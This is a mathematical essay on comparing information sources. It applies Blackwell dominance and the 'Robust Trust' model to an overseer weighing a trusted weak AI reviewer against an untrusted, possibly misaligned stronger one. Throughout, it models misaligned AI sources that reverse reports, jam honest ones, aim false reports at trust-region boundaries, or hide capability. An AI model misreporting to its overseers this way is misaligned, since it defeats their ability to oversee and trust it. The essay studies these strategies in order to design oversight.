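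After n independent reports, the probability that E3 has not revealed the state is 1/2ⁿ. If it has not, an overseer using E3 to imitate E4 must make up reports without knowing the state, so these reports must fit inside the overlap between E4's two rows. The overlap is the sum, over all sequences of n reports, of the smaller of the two probabilities. The imitation works exactly when the overlap is at least 1/2ⁿ. For one report the overlap is 0.2, which is less than 0.5, so E3 does not dominate E4. For six it is 0.0171, which is more than 0.0156, so E3 dominates. E3 also dominates at eight reports and from ten onwards, but not at seven or nine.

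The general condition for two states comes from Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2019), in *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again*. If i is the true state and j the other one, the *Rényi divergence* of source P is

R(t) = 1/(t − 1) × log Σₓ Pᵢ(x)ᵗ Pⱼ(x)¹⁻ᵗ

for each t > 0 other than 1. It measures how strongly the reports favour the truth, and a larger t puts more weight on rare reports that favour it very strongly. At t = 1 the formula has a limit, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average log-likelihood ratio in favour of the true state. Suppose no report from Q comes close to settling the state, and the most extreme likelihood ratios of P and Q differ. Then P dominates Q for every large enough number of reports exactly when P has the higher divergence at every t, whichever state is true.

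A source that dominates at some sample size must have the higher divergences. Each t corresponds to a decision in which a higher divergence means a higher payoff, and the divergence of n independent reports is n times that of one, so the ranking by divergence doesn't depend on n. To prove the converse, Mu and colleagues use large-deviation theory, which estimates how quickly the probability of a misleading run of reports shrinks as the run gets longer. They also give a number of reports that is certain to be enough, though they describe it as far from tight.

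The same divergences show how many reports from one source can replace a report from another. Mu and colleagues show that in large samples a report from P is worth at least r reports from Q, where r is the lowest ratio of their divergences over all t and both states. For T against honest S, the lowest ratio is 0.105, at t = 1/2. In large batches, ten reviews by sources like T are therefore enough to replace each review by S, for every decision. Replacing a single review by S takes at least 17 independent reviews. The overseer can therefore compensate for weaker reviewers by using more of them if their errors are independent, but the errors in seventeen runs of one model on the same code probably would not be.

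Repetition doesn't rank every pair, however. After n reports, E1 has missed a flaw every time with probability 0.4ⁿ, and E2 has flagged safe code every time with probability 0.5ⁿ. The cutoff between the two sources rises from 1.25 to 1.25ⁿ but never disappears. With a loss of 3, for example, E1 becomes the better source at five reports. Moscarini and Smith proposed a looser order in 2002 that lets the number of reports needed depend on the decision. For any given decision with finitely many actions, E1 eventually does at least as well as E2, but no single number of reports is enough for all such decisions.

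### More than two states

For more than two states, Mu and colleagues found necessary conditions for large-sample dominance and conjectured that they are also sufficient. The conditions compare the two sources' Kullback–Leibler divergences for each pair of states and their averages of products of likelihood ratios, which generalise the Rényi divergences. *All you need is log* (June 2026) disproved the conjecture with a pair of three-state sources. One source meets the conditions for dominating the other and does dominate it with two reports, but not at any odd sample size. In September, Liu published a counterexample in which dominance fails at every sample size.

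Each of Liu's sources has two reports. The probabilities of the second report are:

| State | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Honest execution | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Deviation 1 | 4/5 | 3/5 |
| Deviation 2 | 1/5 | 4/15 |

P separates each pair of states better than Q does, but n reports from Q are never a garbling of n reports from P. Each sequence of n reports gives a point whose coordinates are the likelihood ratios of the two deviations to honest execution. Under P, the product of the coordinates is always (16/25)ⁿ, so all of P's points lie on one hyperbola. The point for the sequence in which Q sends its second report every time lies on the same hyperbola. If Q were a garbling of P, this point would be a weighted average of P's points. But the hyperbola curves, so any average of different points on it lies strictly above it, and Q's point would have to coincide with one of P's. That would require 4ᵐ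 = 3ⁿ for some whole number m, which is impossible for n ≥ 1.

Liu adds a decision in which a single report from Q yields a higher expected payoff than one from P. The three states are equally likely. Continuing to deploy an AI agent yields 2 if its execution was honest, auditing it yields 1 if either deviation occurred, and every other outcome yields 0. With P, the best expected payoff is 2/3, the same as with no source, because each possible report leaves the overseer indifferent between the two actions. With Q, the overseer audits if it gives the first possible report and continues if it gives the second, for an expected payoff of 32/45, or about 0.71.

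Wider comparisons show that this failure is limited. If the overseer orders the states as deviation 2, honest execution, deviation 1, then P does at least as well as Q in every monotone decision. The audit decision isn't monotone in that order, because auditing is right for both deviations but wrong for honest execution, which lies between them. For a single report, the deficiency of P relative to Q is 1/15. With these payoffs, that bounds the loss from using P instead of Q at 2/45, which equals the difference between 32/45 and 2/3.

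### When forgetting a distinction helps

Adding noise to what a source observes can raise its value, although adding noise to its reports never can. Rauh and colleagues found this surprising when the noise is *coarse-graining*, which leaves the source unable to distinguish some of the states. In a code-review version of their example, a quarter of all code is flawed, three-eighths is safe and important, and three-eighths is safe and trivial. The fine detector flags all flawed code, two-thirds of the important safe code and none of the trivial code. The coarse detector cannot tell the two kinds of safe code apart, so it flags all flawed code and a third of each safe kind.

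Both detectors flag the same share of safe code overall, so they are equally good for any decision that depends only on whether the code is flawed. But suppose the overseer gains 1 from holding flawed code, 1 from shipping important safe code, and nothing from holding or shipping trivial safe code. The coarse detector yields an expected gain of 1/4 + 3/8 × 2/3 = 1/2, and the fine one yields 1/4 + 3/8 × 1/3 = 3/8. The fine detector does worse because all its false alarms fall on the important safe code that the overseer wants to ship. It has more than twice the mutual information with the state, 0.66 bits against 0.31, but most of the extra information is about trivial code.

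In an Alignment Forum post, Alex Flint proposed using the Blackwell order to formalise knowledge. Flint wanted a way to establish what an AI system knows without relying on its answers, and took the coarse-graining result as a sign of how hard knowledge is to define. A commenter argued that there is no paradox. The two detectors are equally useful for decisions that depend only on whether code is flawed or safe, but the decision that separates them also depends on which safe code is important, so the two findings concern different sets of decisions. The commenter added that someone can always invent a payoff that makes a given piece of information useful, so usefulness for some decision is a poor test of relevance.

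The reply seems right, and the proposal has another problem. The ordering ranks raw data at least as high as anything computed from it, because the overseer could always do the computation. A robot that had only recorded conversations would therefore rank at least as high as one that had worked out human psychology from the same recordings, and Flint hoped to capture the difference between the two.

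### Using a source to reward honest answers

An overseer might also use a source only to check what someone else reports. In *Elicitability*, Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues (2023) study a regulator who cannot monitor a drug company's trials but can run a small trial of its own and pay the company according to how well its report fits the result. A trial with one patient is enough to make the company reveal its average estimate of the drug's success rate, and a trial with two is enough to make it reveal the variance as well.

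In their *elicitation order*, one source is at least as good as another if it can be used to reward truthful reporting of everything that the other can. The condition is again Q = PM, but M can now be any matrix, even one with negative entries, so many kinds of noise do not lower a source's rank. T failed to reproduce honest S earlier because the garbling needed a probability of 1.625, but a payment can be 1.625. Suppose the overseer wants to pay a bonus of 1 whenever honest S reports "clean". Paying 1.625 when T reports "clean" and charging 0.625 when it reports "warning" gives the same expected payment as that bonus in each state, 0.95 if the code is safe and 0.05 if it is flawed.

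A weak trusted source can therefore fully replace a strong one when it is used to discipline a third party. This requires that the third party respond to the expected payment, and that payments be larger to make up for the noise. If the overseer can only pay and never charge, T can no longer replace S in every scheme. Azrieli and colleagues show that this would require M to have no negative entries.

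### Choosing a comparison

An overseer who knows the decision needs none of these orders, because the value formula ranks every pair of sources. The source with the higher value is better for that decision, even if the other does better on entropy or deficiency. An overseer who can assign probabilities to several possible decisions doesn't need the orders either, since the values can be averaged. If the loss from shipping flawed code will be either 1 or 3, E1 is the better choice only if the probability of the lower loss exceeds 5/6.

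An overseer without such probabilities can use Blackwell dominance to choose between sources where it holds. Where it doesn't, partial knowledge of the decision is often enough. For example, an overseer who is sure that the loss exceeds 1.25 can choose E2 over E1 without knowing anything else about the decision. Lehmann's comparison is worth trying if the states have a natural order and caution should rise with severity. Rényi divergences suit an overseer who will collect many independent reports before acting.

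Deficiency is useful to an overseer who knows little beyond the size of the stakes. If payoffs in either state vary by at most R, choosing E1 when E2 was better lowers the expected payoff by at most R/7, while the opposite mistake can lower it by up to R/5. On that basis E1 is the safer choice, even though E2 is better whenever missed flaws are the main worry.

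## Advice from a source that may be adversarial

Every comparison so far has used the table for an honest S. If S may be misaligned, the overseer knows what an honest S would report but not what a dishonest one would. The overseer could take every report at face value or ignore S altogether. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) work out what an overseer should do between these extremes when S is probably, but not certainly, honest.

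### The guarantee

In the model, the overseer knows how often the source will arrive at each posterior, and so how well informed it is. With probability α, the *alignment probability*, the source reports its posterior truthfully. Otherwise it is misaligned, and its report can depend in any way on what it has observed. The overseer may also hold private evidence, which must be independent of the source's evidence given the state.

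The overseer chooses a rule σ that assigns an action to each combination of report and private evidence. The *guarantee* of the rule is

V(σ) = α × E[u | σ, truthful reports] + (1 − α) × inf_β E[u | σ, reports chosen by β],

where β is any way of turning what the source has observed into a report, and inf_β picks out the lowest expected payoff that any such β can bring about. The overseer looks for the rule with the highest guarantee.

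Take the rule "ship if S reports clean, hold if it reports a warning". As before, an honest S makes this worth 0.4, and one that reverses every report, the worst a misaligned S can do, makes it worth −1.4. The guarantee is therefore

0.4α − 1.4(1 − α) = 1.8α − 1.4.

At α = 0.9 this is 0.22. At α = 0.7 it is −0.14, so the overseer does better to hold everything and get 0.

Dworczak and Smolin use the worst case for a misaligned AI because misalignment can take many forms, so the overseer cannot rule out any particular output. They do not assume that the AI intends to hurt its user. They compare the formula to a criterion that Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951, under which a decision-maker maximises a weighted sum of the best-case and worst-case payoffs. Truthful reporting is the best case here because a source that actively tried to maximise the overseer's payoff could do no better.

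In *Robust Trust*, the weight is a probability. Fudenberg and Liang use the same criterion in the June 2026 version of their paper, but their weight represents how much downside risk the designer will accept. The difference matters in practice because an overseer can be wrong about a probability and can look for evidence about it.

### All or nothing with two actions

The ship-or-hold decision has a simple solution when the overseer has no private evidence. Let G be the expected gain from shipping, counted over the reports that would make shipping the better action if they came from an honest source. Let L be the expected loss from shipping, counted over the reports that would make holding better if they came from an honest source. For S at the original payoffs, G = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and L = 0.5 × 2.8 = 1.4.

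Following the source guarantees αG − (1 − α)L. Always holding yields 0 and always shipping yields G − L. Following beats both when

α > max(L, G) / (L + G),

which is 1.4/1.8, or about 0.78, in the example. Above this threshold the overseer should follow every report, and below it none. Partial compliance, such as shipping only half of the code that S passes, never does better than both, because the guarantee is linear in the probability of shipping after each report.

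Bayes' rule gives the same number. If a misaligned S reverses its reports, the probability of safety after a clean report is 0.95α + 0.05(1 − α), which reaches the required 75% at α ≈ 0.78.

The threshold depends on the decision as much as on the source. In the following table, honest S's error rate stays at 5%, while the prior and the loss from shipping flawed code vary.

| Code that is safe | Loss if flawed | G | L | Best action without advice | Threshold for α |
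|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.450 | 0.450 | Either | 0.50 |
| 50% | 3 | 0.400 | 1.400 | Hold | 0.78 |
| 50% | 10 | 0.225 | 4.725 | Hold | 0.95 |
| 75% | 3 | 0.675 | 0.675 | Either | 0.50 |
| 95% | 3 | 0.895 | 0.095 | Ship | 0.90 |

The threshold is never below one half, and it is exactly one half when the overseer was undecided before consulting S. In the last row, without advice, the overseer would ship everything. An honest S would add 0.095 by catching most of the flaws, but a misaligned S could make the overseer hold back nearly all the safe code, so the overseer needs to be 90% sure that S is aligned. Greater accuracy hardly lowers the threshold. At the original payoffs, α would have to be above 0.75 even if S never erred when honest.

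For the treatment that works for 40% of patients, G is 0.4 and L is 0.6, so by the same formula a doctor should follow the AI only if α exceeds 0.6. Fudenberg and Liang then let the designer fix the share of patients who receive treatment. With the share fixed at 40%, a misaligned AI can no longer get all the wrong patients treated, so the worst case improves from −0.6 to −0.4 and the threshold falls to 0.5. Such a quota would not help the code overseer, because a misaligned S that reverses its reports gets half of the code shipped, just as an honest S does.

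### Why extreme reports get clipped

Most overseers have more than two options. They can choose how many hours of human review to order, or combine the report with their own tests. They can therefore trust the report to different degrees, and the main theorem of Dworczak and Smolin describes the form this trust takes.

A misaligned source can trigger any response that the overseer is prepared to make to some report, so it triggers the one with the lowest expected payoff given what it has observed. If the source is honest, the best the overseer can do is use the response with the highest expected payoff. Allowing another response can therefore only help if the source is honest and only hurt if it is misaligned, so the overseer has to decide which responses to allow.

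Each response in the best collection is optimal for some belief about the state. The overseer therefore never gains from, for example, deliberately misusing private evidence or taking an action that no belief would justify. A set of beliefs can then represent the collection of responses, and Dworczak and Smolin call this set the *trust region*. If the reported belief lies inside the region, the overseer takes the report at face value. If it lies outside, the overseer acts as if the source had reported the closest belief in the region, which is always on the boundary.

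"Closest" refers to the *Bregman distance*, which measures distance in payoffs. Let U(m) be the overseer's best expected payoff at belief m. With two states, the distance from m to m′ is

D(m, m′) = U(m) − U(m′) − U′(m′)(m − m′).

The last two terms, U(m′) + U′(m′)(m − m′), give the expected payoff of someone who acts on m′ when m is correct, so D is the expected payoff lost through the mistake. On a graph, D is the gap at m between the curve U and its tangent at m′. Clipping an honest report to the closest point in the region minimizes this loss. A misaligned source aims for the point in the region farthest from its own belief.

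The trust region can always be a single connected piece. Suppose the overseer already allows two responses and adds a third whose payoff in every state is a weighted average of theirs. In each state, the third response pays at least as much as the worse of the first two, so a misaligned source can't use it to do more harm, and it may be useful after an honest report. With more than two states, the region can still have an awkward shape, because payoffs that lie on a straight line may belong to beliefs that lie on a curve.

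### A worked case with two states

Suppose the overseer must state a probability a that the code is safe, and loses the squared error, which is (1 − a)² if the code is safe and a² if it is flawed. The prior is 1/2, and an honest source is equally likely to arrive at any posterior between 0 and 1. The best estimate at belief μ is μ itself, so U(μ) = −μ(1 − μ), and the Bregman distance is (m − m′)².

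With two states, the trust region is an interval, which by symmetry is [c, 1 − c] here. A misaligned source sends a low report if it believes the code is probably safe and a high report if it believes the code is probably flawed. Dworczak and Smolin calculate the belief at which the report switches as an average over the interval, weighted by the curvature U″. Because the curvature is constant here, that belief is the midpoint, 1/2.

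Their conditions for the two boundaries are that all the reports at or below the lower boundary must come, on average, from sources whose belief equals that boundary, and likewise at the top. For the lower boundary this gives

[α ∫₀ᶜ μ dμ + (1 − α) ∫½¹ μ dμ] / [αc + (1 − α)/2] = c.

The integrals are c²/2 and 3/8. Multiplying out gives

4αc² + 4(1 − α)c − 3(1 − α) = 0,

and the positive root is

c = [−(1 − α) + √((1 − α)(1 + 2α))] / (2α).

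Dworczak and Smolin give this formula for a medical example with the same curvature. The quadratic-loss derivation above and the figures below are new calculations from their conditions. The table shows the overseer's expected squared error, assuming a misaligned source makes that error as large as it can. The error is 0.250 for an overseer who ignores the source and 0.167 for one who relies on a source that is certain to be honest.

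| α | Trust region | Error with clipping | Error with every report at face value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.247 | 0.400 |
| 0.80 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.225 | 0.283 |
| 0.90 | 0.24 to 0.76 | 0.203 | 0.225 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 to 0.92 | 0.172 | 0.173 |

At α = 0.8, an overseer who believes every report does worse than one who ignores the source, and one who clips does better than either. At α = 0.99, clipping still excludes 16% of honest reports but barely changes the error. The boundary moves slowly as alignment improves, roughly with the square root of 1 − α, so the overseer can trust reports up to 97% only when α reaches about 0.999.

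The overseer should not take extreme reports at face value, because both honest and misaligned sources send them. At α = 0.8, about 72% of the reports below 0.33 come from an honest source, whose belief that the code is safe averages 0.16. The other 28% come from a misaligned source, whose belief averages 0.75. The weighted average is 0.33, so the overseer should assign that probability after any report below 0.33. Reports inside the region come only from honest sources, because a misaligned source does more damage by reporting at the boundary.

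In the medical example, a doctor combines an AI's reading of an X-ray with an interview and decides whether to order further tests. There are only two actions, but the interview gives the doctor private evidence of varying strength, so each change in the AI's report affects the decision for some patients. If α is 0.8 and errors in both directions are equally serious, the doctor treats an AI report of 99% as 67%. The doctor then orders tests unless the chance of illness based on the interview alone is below 33%. If the doctor fully trusted the AI, that cutoff would be 1%.

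If the right decision matters more for sick patients than for healthy ones, the trust region moves up. The doctor accepts higher reported probabilities of illness at face value than before and becomes more suspicious of low ones. In general, the region shifts towards beliefs at which new information changes the best action less, because a false report does less harm there.

### Why the overseer need not be bound by the rule

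In theory, an overseer can announce a clipping rule and have no reason to drop it once a report arrives. A misaligned source that wants the lowest response is indifferent between all reports below the boundary, since they all trigger the same response. It can therefore spread its false reports among them so that each one leaves the overseer with a posterior of exactly 0.33. An overseer who knows how the source spreads its reports and applies Bayes' rule will do what the clipping rule prescribes.

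The overseer and the misaligned source are playing a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and these two strategies are best replies to each other. The order of moves therefore makes no difference, and the overseer can guarantee as much as if it knew the misaligned source's strategy in advance. *Robust Trust* states in its abstract that "commitment has no value to the agent". To prove that a proposed rule is optimal, it is enough to find a worst-case reporting strategy against which the rule is the best reply to every report.

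The degree of commitment doesn't change what the decision-maker can guarantee in a zero-sum game, but it can in other games. *Adversarial Elicitation* (Iakovlev, 2026) studies an adviser who wants a high action whatever the state. In that setting, full commitment guarantees no more than having no adviser, but a plan that binds only with some probability can guarantee more.

### How much alignment is enough

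Below some level of α, a misaligned source can *jam* the honest one by choosing false reports so that no report moves the overseer from the prior. Dworczak and Smolin call the level above which jamming is impossible the *minimal viable alignment*. The source never raises the guarantee below this level, but above it, it does so at least in every decision where every change of belief is of some use to the overseer.

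With two states, the minimal viable alignment is always 1/2. If S is as likely to reverse its reports as to send them truthfully, a clean report is equally likely whether the code is safe or flawed. This level doesn't depend on the source's accuracy, so it would be the same for S and T if both were untrusted.

Jamming can be harder with more states. Suppose there are N states, and with probability α the source is honest and names the true one exactly. To jam it, a misaligned source has to make each report equally likely in every state. The report "state 1" appears with probability at least α when state 1 is true, so it must appear at least that often in every other state too. The same holds for all N reports, and their probabilities in any one state add up to 1, so jamming is impossible once α exceeds 1/N. This threshold falls as N grows because the misaligned source has to send N − 1 different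 false reports in each state, rather than the single one it needs when there are two states.

Suppose code is either sound or has one of three kinds of flaw, all four possibilities are equally likely, and the overseer receives 1 for naming the right one and 0 otherwise. Guessing without advice has an expected payoff of 0.25. Following the source yields 1 if it is aligned and at worst 0 if it is not, so the guaranteed expected payoff is α, the probability that the source is aligned. A source that is 30% likely to be aligned is therefore worth consulting, though the gain over guessing is only 0.05.

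Minimal viable alignment depends on how well the source can distinguish the states, as well as on how many states there are. Dworczak and Smolin measure this ability by the *rank* R of the matrix whose columns are the source's posteriors. The rank is the largest number of columns of which none is a weighted sum of the others. Minimal viable alignment lies between 1/R and 1/2, and equals 1/R when the source has exactly R possible reports. Liu's monitor A, with three reports on three states, has rank 3 and a minimal viable alignment of 1/3. A source that only reports whether something is wrong has rank 2, so it needs an alignment of 1/2 however many kinds of flaw there are.

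A high rank doesn't always lower the requirement. In one of their examples, the source's beliefs are spread evenly in all directions around a central belief, and the decision has the same symmetry. Each belief then has an opposite that a misaligned source can use to cancel it, so the level is 1/2 for any number of states. If the distance from the centre is uniformly distributed, the trust region at α = 0.8 extends 35% of the way to the most extreme beliefs, the same proportion as in the two-state case above.

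Dworczak and Smolin conclude that when there are many states, even an AI that is very unlikely to be aligned can be robustly useful. They are right that the gain can be positive, but it may be too small to justify consulting the AI. The overseer's choices also have to be as fine-grained as the information. An overseer who can only ship or hold still needs α above 1/2, even if the source can distinguish a hundred kinds of flaw.

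### What the overseer must already know

The model takes α as given, and a wrong value can make consulting the source worse than ignoring it. Suppose the overseer in the squared-error case believes α is 0.99 and trusts reports between 0.08 and 0.92, but α is really 0.8. The worst-case error is then 0.260, compared with 0.250 from ignoring the source. Ignoring the source gives a lower worst-case error whenever the true α is below about 0.82.

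Being uncertain about α is less of a problem than using the wrong value. For any fixed rule, the guarantee is linear in α, so an overseer who can assign probabilities to different values of α needs only its expected value. An overseer who knows only a range should use the lower end. The value could come from testing, but α is not the share of honest reports. A source that reports truthfully in 99 reviews and lies in the hundredth because that one matters to it counts as misaligned in this model.

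The overseer also has to know what information the source has, because the trust region depends on how often an honest source would hold extreme beliefs. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) drops this assumption. Its designer knows neither what the AI wants nor what it can observe or do, and a capable AI can pose as a less capable one, though not the reverse. An overseer should worry about hidden capability because it can raise the threshold for α. Suppose a source appears to be right 70% of the time, like T, and shipping flawed code brings a loss of 1. If a misaligned source knows no more than an honest one, the threshold is 0.5. If the misaligned source is secretly never wrong, it can get all flawed code shipped and all safe code held. The guarantee from following the source is then 0.2α − 0.5(1 − α), which raises the threshold to 0.71.

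Fudenberg and Liang remove the assumption in a different way. Their designer does not know how the AI's inputs relate to the outcome, and so protects against misalignment by limiting both those inputs and the number of patients treated. Dworczak and Smolin's overseer knows how good the source's information is and only has to decide how to respond to it.

In the model, an honest source reports the correct posterior given what it has observed. A real AI can try to be honest and still report 99% when its evidence supports only 85%. The model has no separate category for such a source, so α has to be the probability that the reports are both honest and correctly calibrated. Clipping gives some protection against overconfidence. At α = 0.9, for example, the overseer treats reports of 99% and 85% both as 76%. Clipping does not protect against double counting, which occurs when the source has already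 seen the evidence that the overseer regards as private.

The model also has only two kinds of source and one decision. Fudenberg and Liang make the same simplification, and list partial alignment and repeated interaction among the questions they leave open. Over many reviews, an overseer could compare reports with what later happened to the code, and a misaligned source would have to weigh the harm it could do now against the risk of losing its influence. A source may also be biased without being hostile, and a rule designed for the worst case may waste much of its information.

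Whether the worst case is the right standard depends on what the overseer knows about misaligned sources. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) uses expected value rather than the worst case. By that standard, it can be rational to delegate particular kinds of problem even to a moderately misaligned AI, if its greater accuracy or reach brings enough benefit.

The two standards can lead to opposite choices. Suppose α is 0.7 in the original shipping decision, and a misaligned S would reverse only a tenth of its reports. Following S would then be worth 0.22 even if S were certainly misaligned, and 0.35 on average. An overseer using the worst-case rule would ignore S and get 0. But if a misaligned S would reverse every report, following S is worth −0.14 on average. An overseer who considers only these two possibilities should follow S unless the chance of complete reversal,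 given misalignment, is above 71%.

Few overseers could defend a precise figure for that chance, but many would be confident that it is below 71%, and for them the worst-case rule is too cautious. The rule is easier to justify when a misaligned source can learn how the overseer responds to reports. The source's past lies are then poor evidence of its future ones, because it may have tailored them to a different way of responding.

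## When a trusted weaker source can replace an untrusted stronger one

To decide whether T can replace S, the overseer has to compare T's fixed table with one that depends on how a misaligned S chooses to report. In Dworczak and Smolin's model, S reports truthfully with probability α and otherwise can report anything. The calculation here is new and applies Blackwell's garbling test to that model. When each reviewer has only two possible reports, it gives a single threshold for α, about 0.72 in the running example. Below the threshold, T guarantees at least as much as S in every decision, and above it S guarantees at least as much as T.

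### The substitution test

Suppose a misaligned S observes the same evidence as an honest one, so its observation is wrong 5% of the time. Let u be the overall probability that S reports "warning" when it observes "clean", and v the overall probability that it reports "clean" when it observes "warning". S is truthful with probability α, so neither u nor v can exceed 1 − α. Both equal 1 − α if a misaligned S always reports the opposite of what it observes.

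If α is above 1/2, inverting does the most damage in every decision, because the result is a garbling of what any other misreporting leaves. To see this, take the reports that some other strategy produces and pass them through a device that turns "clean" into "warning" with probability

[(1 − v)(1 − α) − uα] / (1 − u − v),

and "warning" into "clean" with the same probability after exchanging u and v. Multiplying out shows that the device's output reverses each observation with probability exactly 1 − α, as inverting does. The formula gives a genuine probability. Its denominator is positive because u + v is at most 2(1 − α), which is below 1. Its numerator is not negative, because 1 − v is at least α and u is at most 1 − α. The chance of leaving a report unchanged has the numerator (1 − v)α − u(1 − α), which is at least α² − (1 − α)² and therefore positive.

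With a misaligned S that inverts, the overseer receives a correct report with probability

q = 0.95α + 0.05(1 − α) = 0.05 + 0.9α.

T is correct with probability 0.70. Each reviewer's error rate is now the same in both states, so the more accurate reviewer dominates. T and the worst-case S are equally accurate at α = 13/18, or about 0.72. Below that, T dominates, including when α is below 1/2 and a misaligned S can make its reports worthless. This threshold equals the share of honest S's reports that, as shown earlier, a noisy device must leave unchanged to produce T, because an S that inverts its reports when misaligned acts as such a device.

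Because the conflict is zero-sum, the overseer doesn't have to know in advance that a misaligned S would invert its reports. In the original shipping decision, the worst-case S has a value of 2q − 1.5, or 1.8α − 1.4, which is the same as the guarantee found earlier for following S.

For other accuracies, let s be the probability that an honest S is right and t the probability that T is right, with s at least as high as t. T dominates the worst-case S when α is below (s + t − 1) / (2s − 1), which gives these thresholds:

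| Accuracy of T | Honest S right 90% of the time | Honest S right 95% of the time | Honest S always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 70% | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

If S never errs when it is honest, the threshold equals T's accuracy. A trusted reviewer that is right 70% of the time can then replace the untrusted one whenever the overseer is less than 70% sure that the untrusted one is aligned. Improving T's accuracy raises the threshold by almost the same amount, while making S more accurate barely lowers it.

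In a particular decision, T may be able to replace S at higher values of α too. If shipping flawed code brings a loss of 3, consulting S has no guaranteed value until α passes 0.78. So although S dominates T when α is between 13/18 (about 0.72) and 0.78, both are worth 0 in that range. If the loss is 1, S is the better source as soon as α exceeds 13/18. If S also costs 0.10 more than T, in units of the gain from shipping safe code, that cutoff rises and the overseer should prefer T until α reaches 0.83.

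If a trusted source has uneven error rates, there may be a range of α in which neither source dominates. E2, which flags all flawed code and half of safe code, dominates the worst-case S up to α = 0.69. Above that, neither dominates, even when S is certain to be honest, because only E2 can make the overseer certain that code is safe. In the original decision, E2 is worth 0.25, and S guarantees more only if α exceeds 0.92.

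### Adding S to T

Suppose α is 0.75. S then dominates T even in the worst case, but a clean report from S leaves the overseer only 72.5% sure that the code is safe, and one from T leaves the overseer 70% sure. Neither justifies shipping on its own. If the reviewers' errors are independent once the state is fixed, two clean reports together raise the probability of safety to

0.7 × 0.725 / (0.7 × 0.725 + 0.3 × 0.275) = 0.86,

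and the overseer ships. The pair is worth 0.5 × (0.5075 − 3 × 0.0825) = 0.13. Inverting is still the worst strategy for a misaligned S here, because adding an independent source to two others preserves dominance between them.

Consulting S as well as T improves this decision when 0.7q exceeds 3 × 0.3 × (1 − q), which happens when α exceeds about 0.57. T stops being a full replacement for S at α = 0.72. So for α between 0.57 and 0.72, T is the better reviewer in every decision, but the overseer in this one should still consult S.

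| α | T alone | S alone | Both | Best rule with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Hold everything |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | Ship if both report "clean" |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | Ship if both report "clean" |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.20 | Ship if both report "clean" |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 | Follow S |

T also remains useful as S becomes more trustworthy, until α passes 0.92. Above that value, a clean report from S outweighs a warning from T, and T adds nothing.

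If S charges for each review, the overseer should consult T first. After a warning from T, the overseer will hold regardless of what S reports, so S is worth paying for only after T reports "clean", which happens half the time. At α = 0.75, the overseer can therefore pay up to 0.26 per review by S. At a price of 0.10, S is worth consulting only if α exceeds 0.64.

### Complements and substitutes

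At α = 0.75, T and S are each worth nothing alone but have positive value together. Economists call such sources complements. *When are signals complements or substitutes?*, by Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer, defines two signals as complements if each becomes more valuable in every decision problem when the other is available, and as substitutes if each becomes less valuable in every decision problem.

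T and S meet neither definition. With a loss of 1 and α still at 0.75, T is worth 0.20, S is worth 0.225, and the pair is also worth 0.225, because the overseer follows S whenever the two disagree. Once the overseer has one reviewer, the other now adds little or nothing. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, therefore define substitutes and complements for a given decision and prior. Their simplest substitutes are two copies of the same random bit. Their simplest complements are two independent bits when the overseer wants to know whether they match, because neither bit helps without the other.

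Their results on choosing sources under a budget apply to an overseer assembling a panel of reviewers. If the sources are substitutes, efficient algorithms can find a panel worth at least 63% of the best one. If they are complements, no algorithm can guarantee any fraction of the best value without evaluating an enormous number of combinations. The running example shows this difficulty on a small scale. At α = 0.75, an overseer who adds one reviewer at a time, and only if that reviewer immediately raises the expected payoff, will choose neither T nor S and miss the 0.13 gain from using both.

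*All Substitution Is Local* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) proves that one source can lower the value of another only if at least one of the first source's reports would, on its own, change the overseer's action. With a loss of 3, no report from T would do this, so T can't lower the value of S. This follows because T alone adds nothing, and T and S together are worth at least as much as S alone. The result holds even if the two sources' errors are correlated.

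When one source's report changes the action, a second source can become more or less valuable. Shah and colleagues give an example with three states, a safe default action and two risky actions. One source helps to detect the first state and the other helps to detect the second. At one prior, each source is useful alone, and consulting the first multiplies the value of the second by 2.25 because the two sources help to decide whether to leave the default for different risky actions. At another prior, both sources help to choose between the two risky actions, and consulting the first cuts the value of the second from 2.5 to about 0.09.

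### How shared errors change the value of a second source

The 0.13 figure assumes independent errors. Cheng and Börgers (2024), in *Diversity, Disagreement, and Information Aggregation*, study how much that assumption matters by fixing the accuracy of two truthful experts and varying only how their errors coincide. In one example, the first expert is right 80% of the time and the second 60%. In the shipping decision with a loss of 3, the first expert alone is worth 0.10. Adding the second raises this to 0.12 if their errors are independent, but adds nothing if the second expert's report is a noisy copy of the first's. In a third case, where they disagree more often than independent experts would, the pair is worth 0.17.

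Cheng and Börgers prove that some arrangement with more disagreement between the sources always dominates independence, because agreement then becomes stronger evidence. They also prove that when there are two states and each source has two possible reports, exactly one arrangement is worst for every decision.

Frequent agreement between two experts is weak evidence that one is redundant. Suppose the 60% expert repeats every mistake of the 80% expert and adds some of its own. They then disagree as rarely as their accuracies allow, but whenever they disagree, the better expert is right. If the loss from shipping flawed code is 5, consulting the better expert alone is worth nothing, but consulting both is worth 0.10. If their errors were independent, consulting both would be worth only 0.04.

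An overseer often knows how accurate each source is but not how their errors are correlated. For this case, de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2021), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, look for the rule with the best expected payoff under the worst possible correlation. With two states and two actions, that rule uses only the single best source. For accuracies of 0.70 and 0.725 in the original shipping decision, the guaranteed expected payoff is then 0 instead of 0.13.

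The result depends on the decision having only two actions. In an example by de Oliveira and colleagues, a health agency knows how cough and fever each relate to Covid and flu, but not how the two symptoms occur together. For one treatment, it should look only at cough, which guarantees an expected payoff of 8.5. If it must also decide on a second treatment, for flu, it should base the first decision on cough and the second on fever, which guarantees 17. Using either symptom alone for both decisions would guarantee 15. Specialised sources are therefore worth having even when the overseer knows nothing about how their errors coincide.

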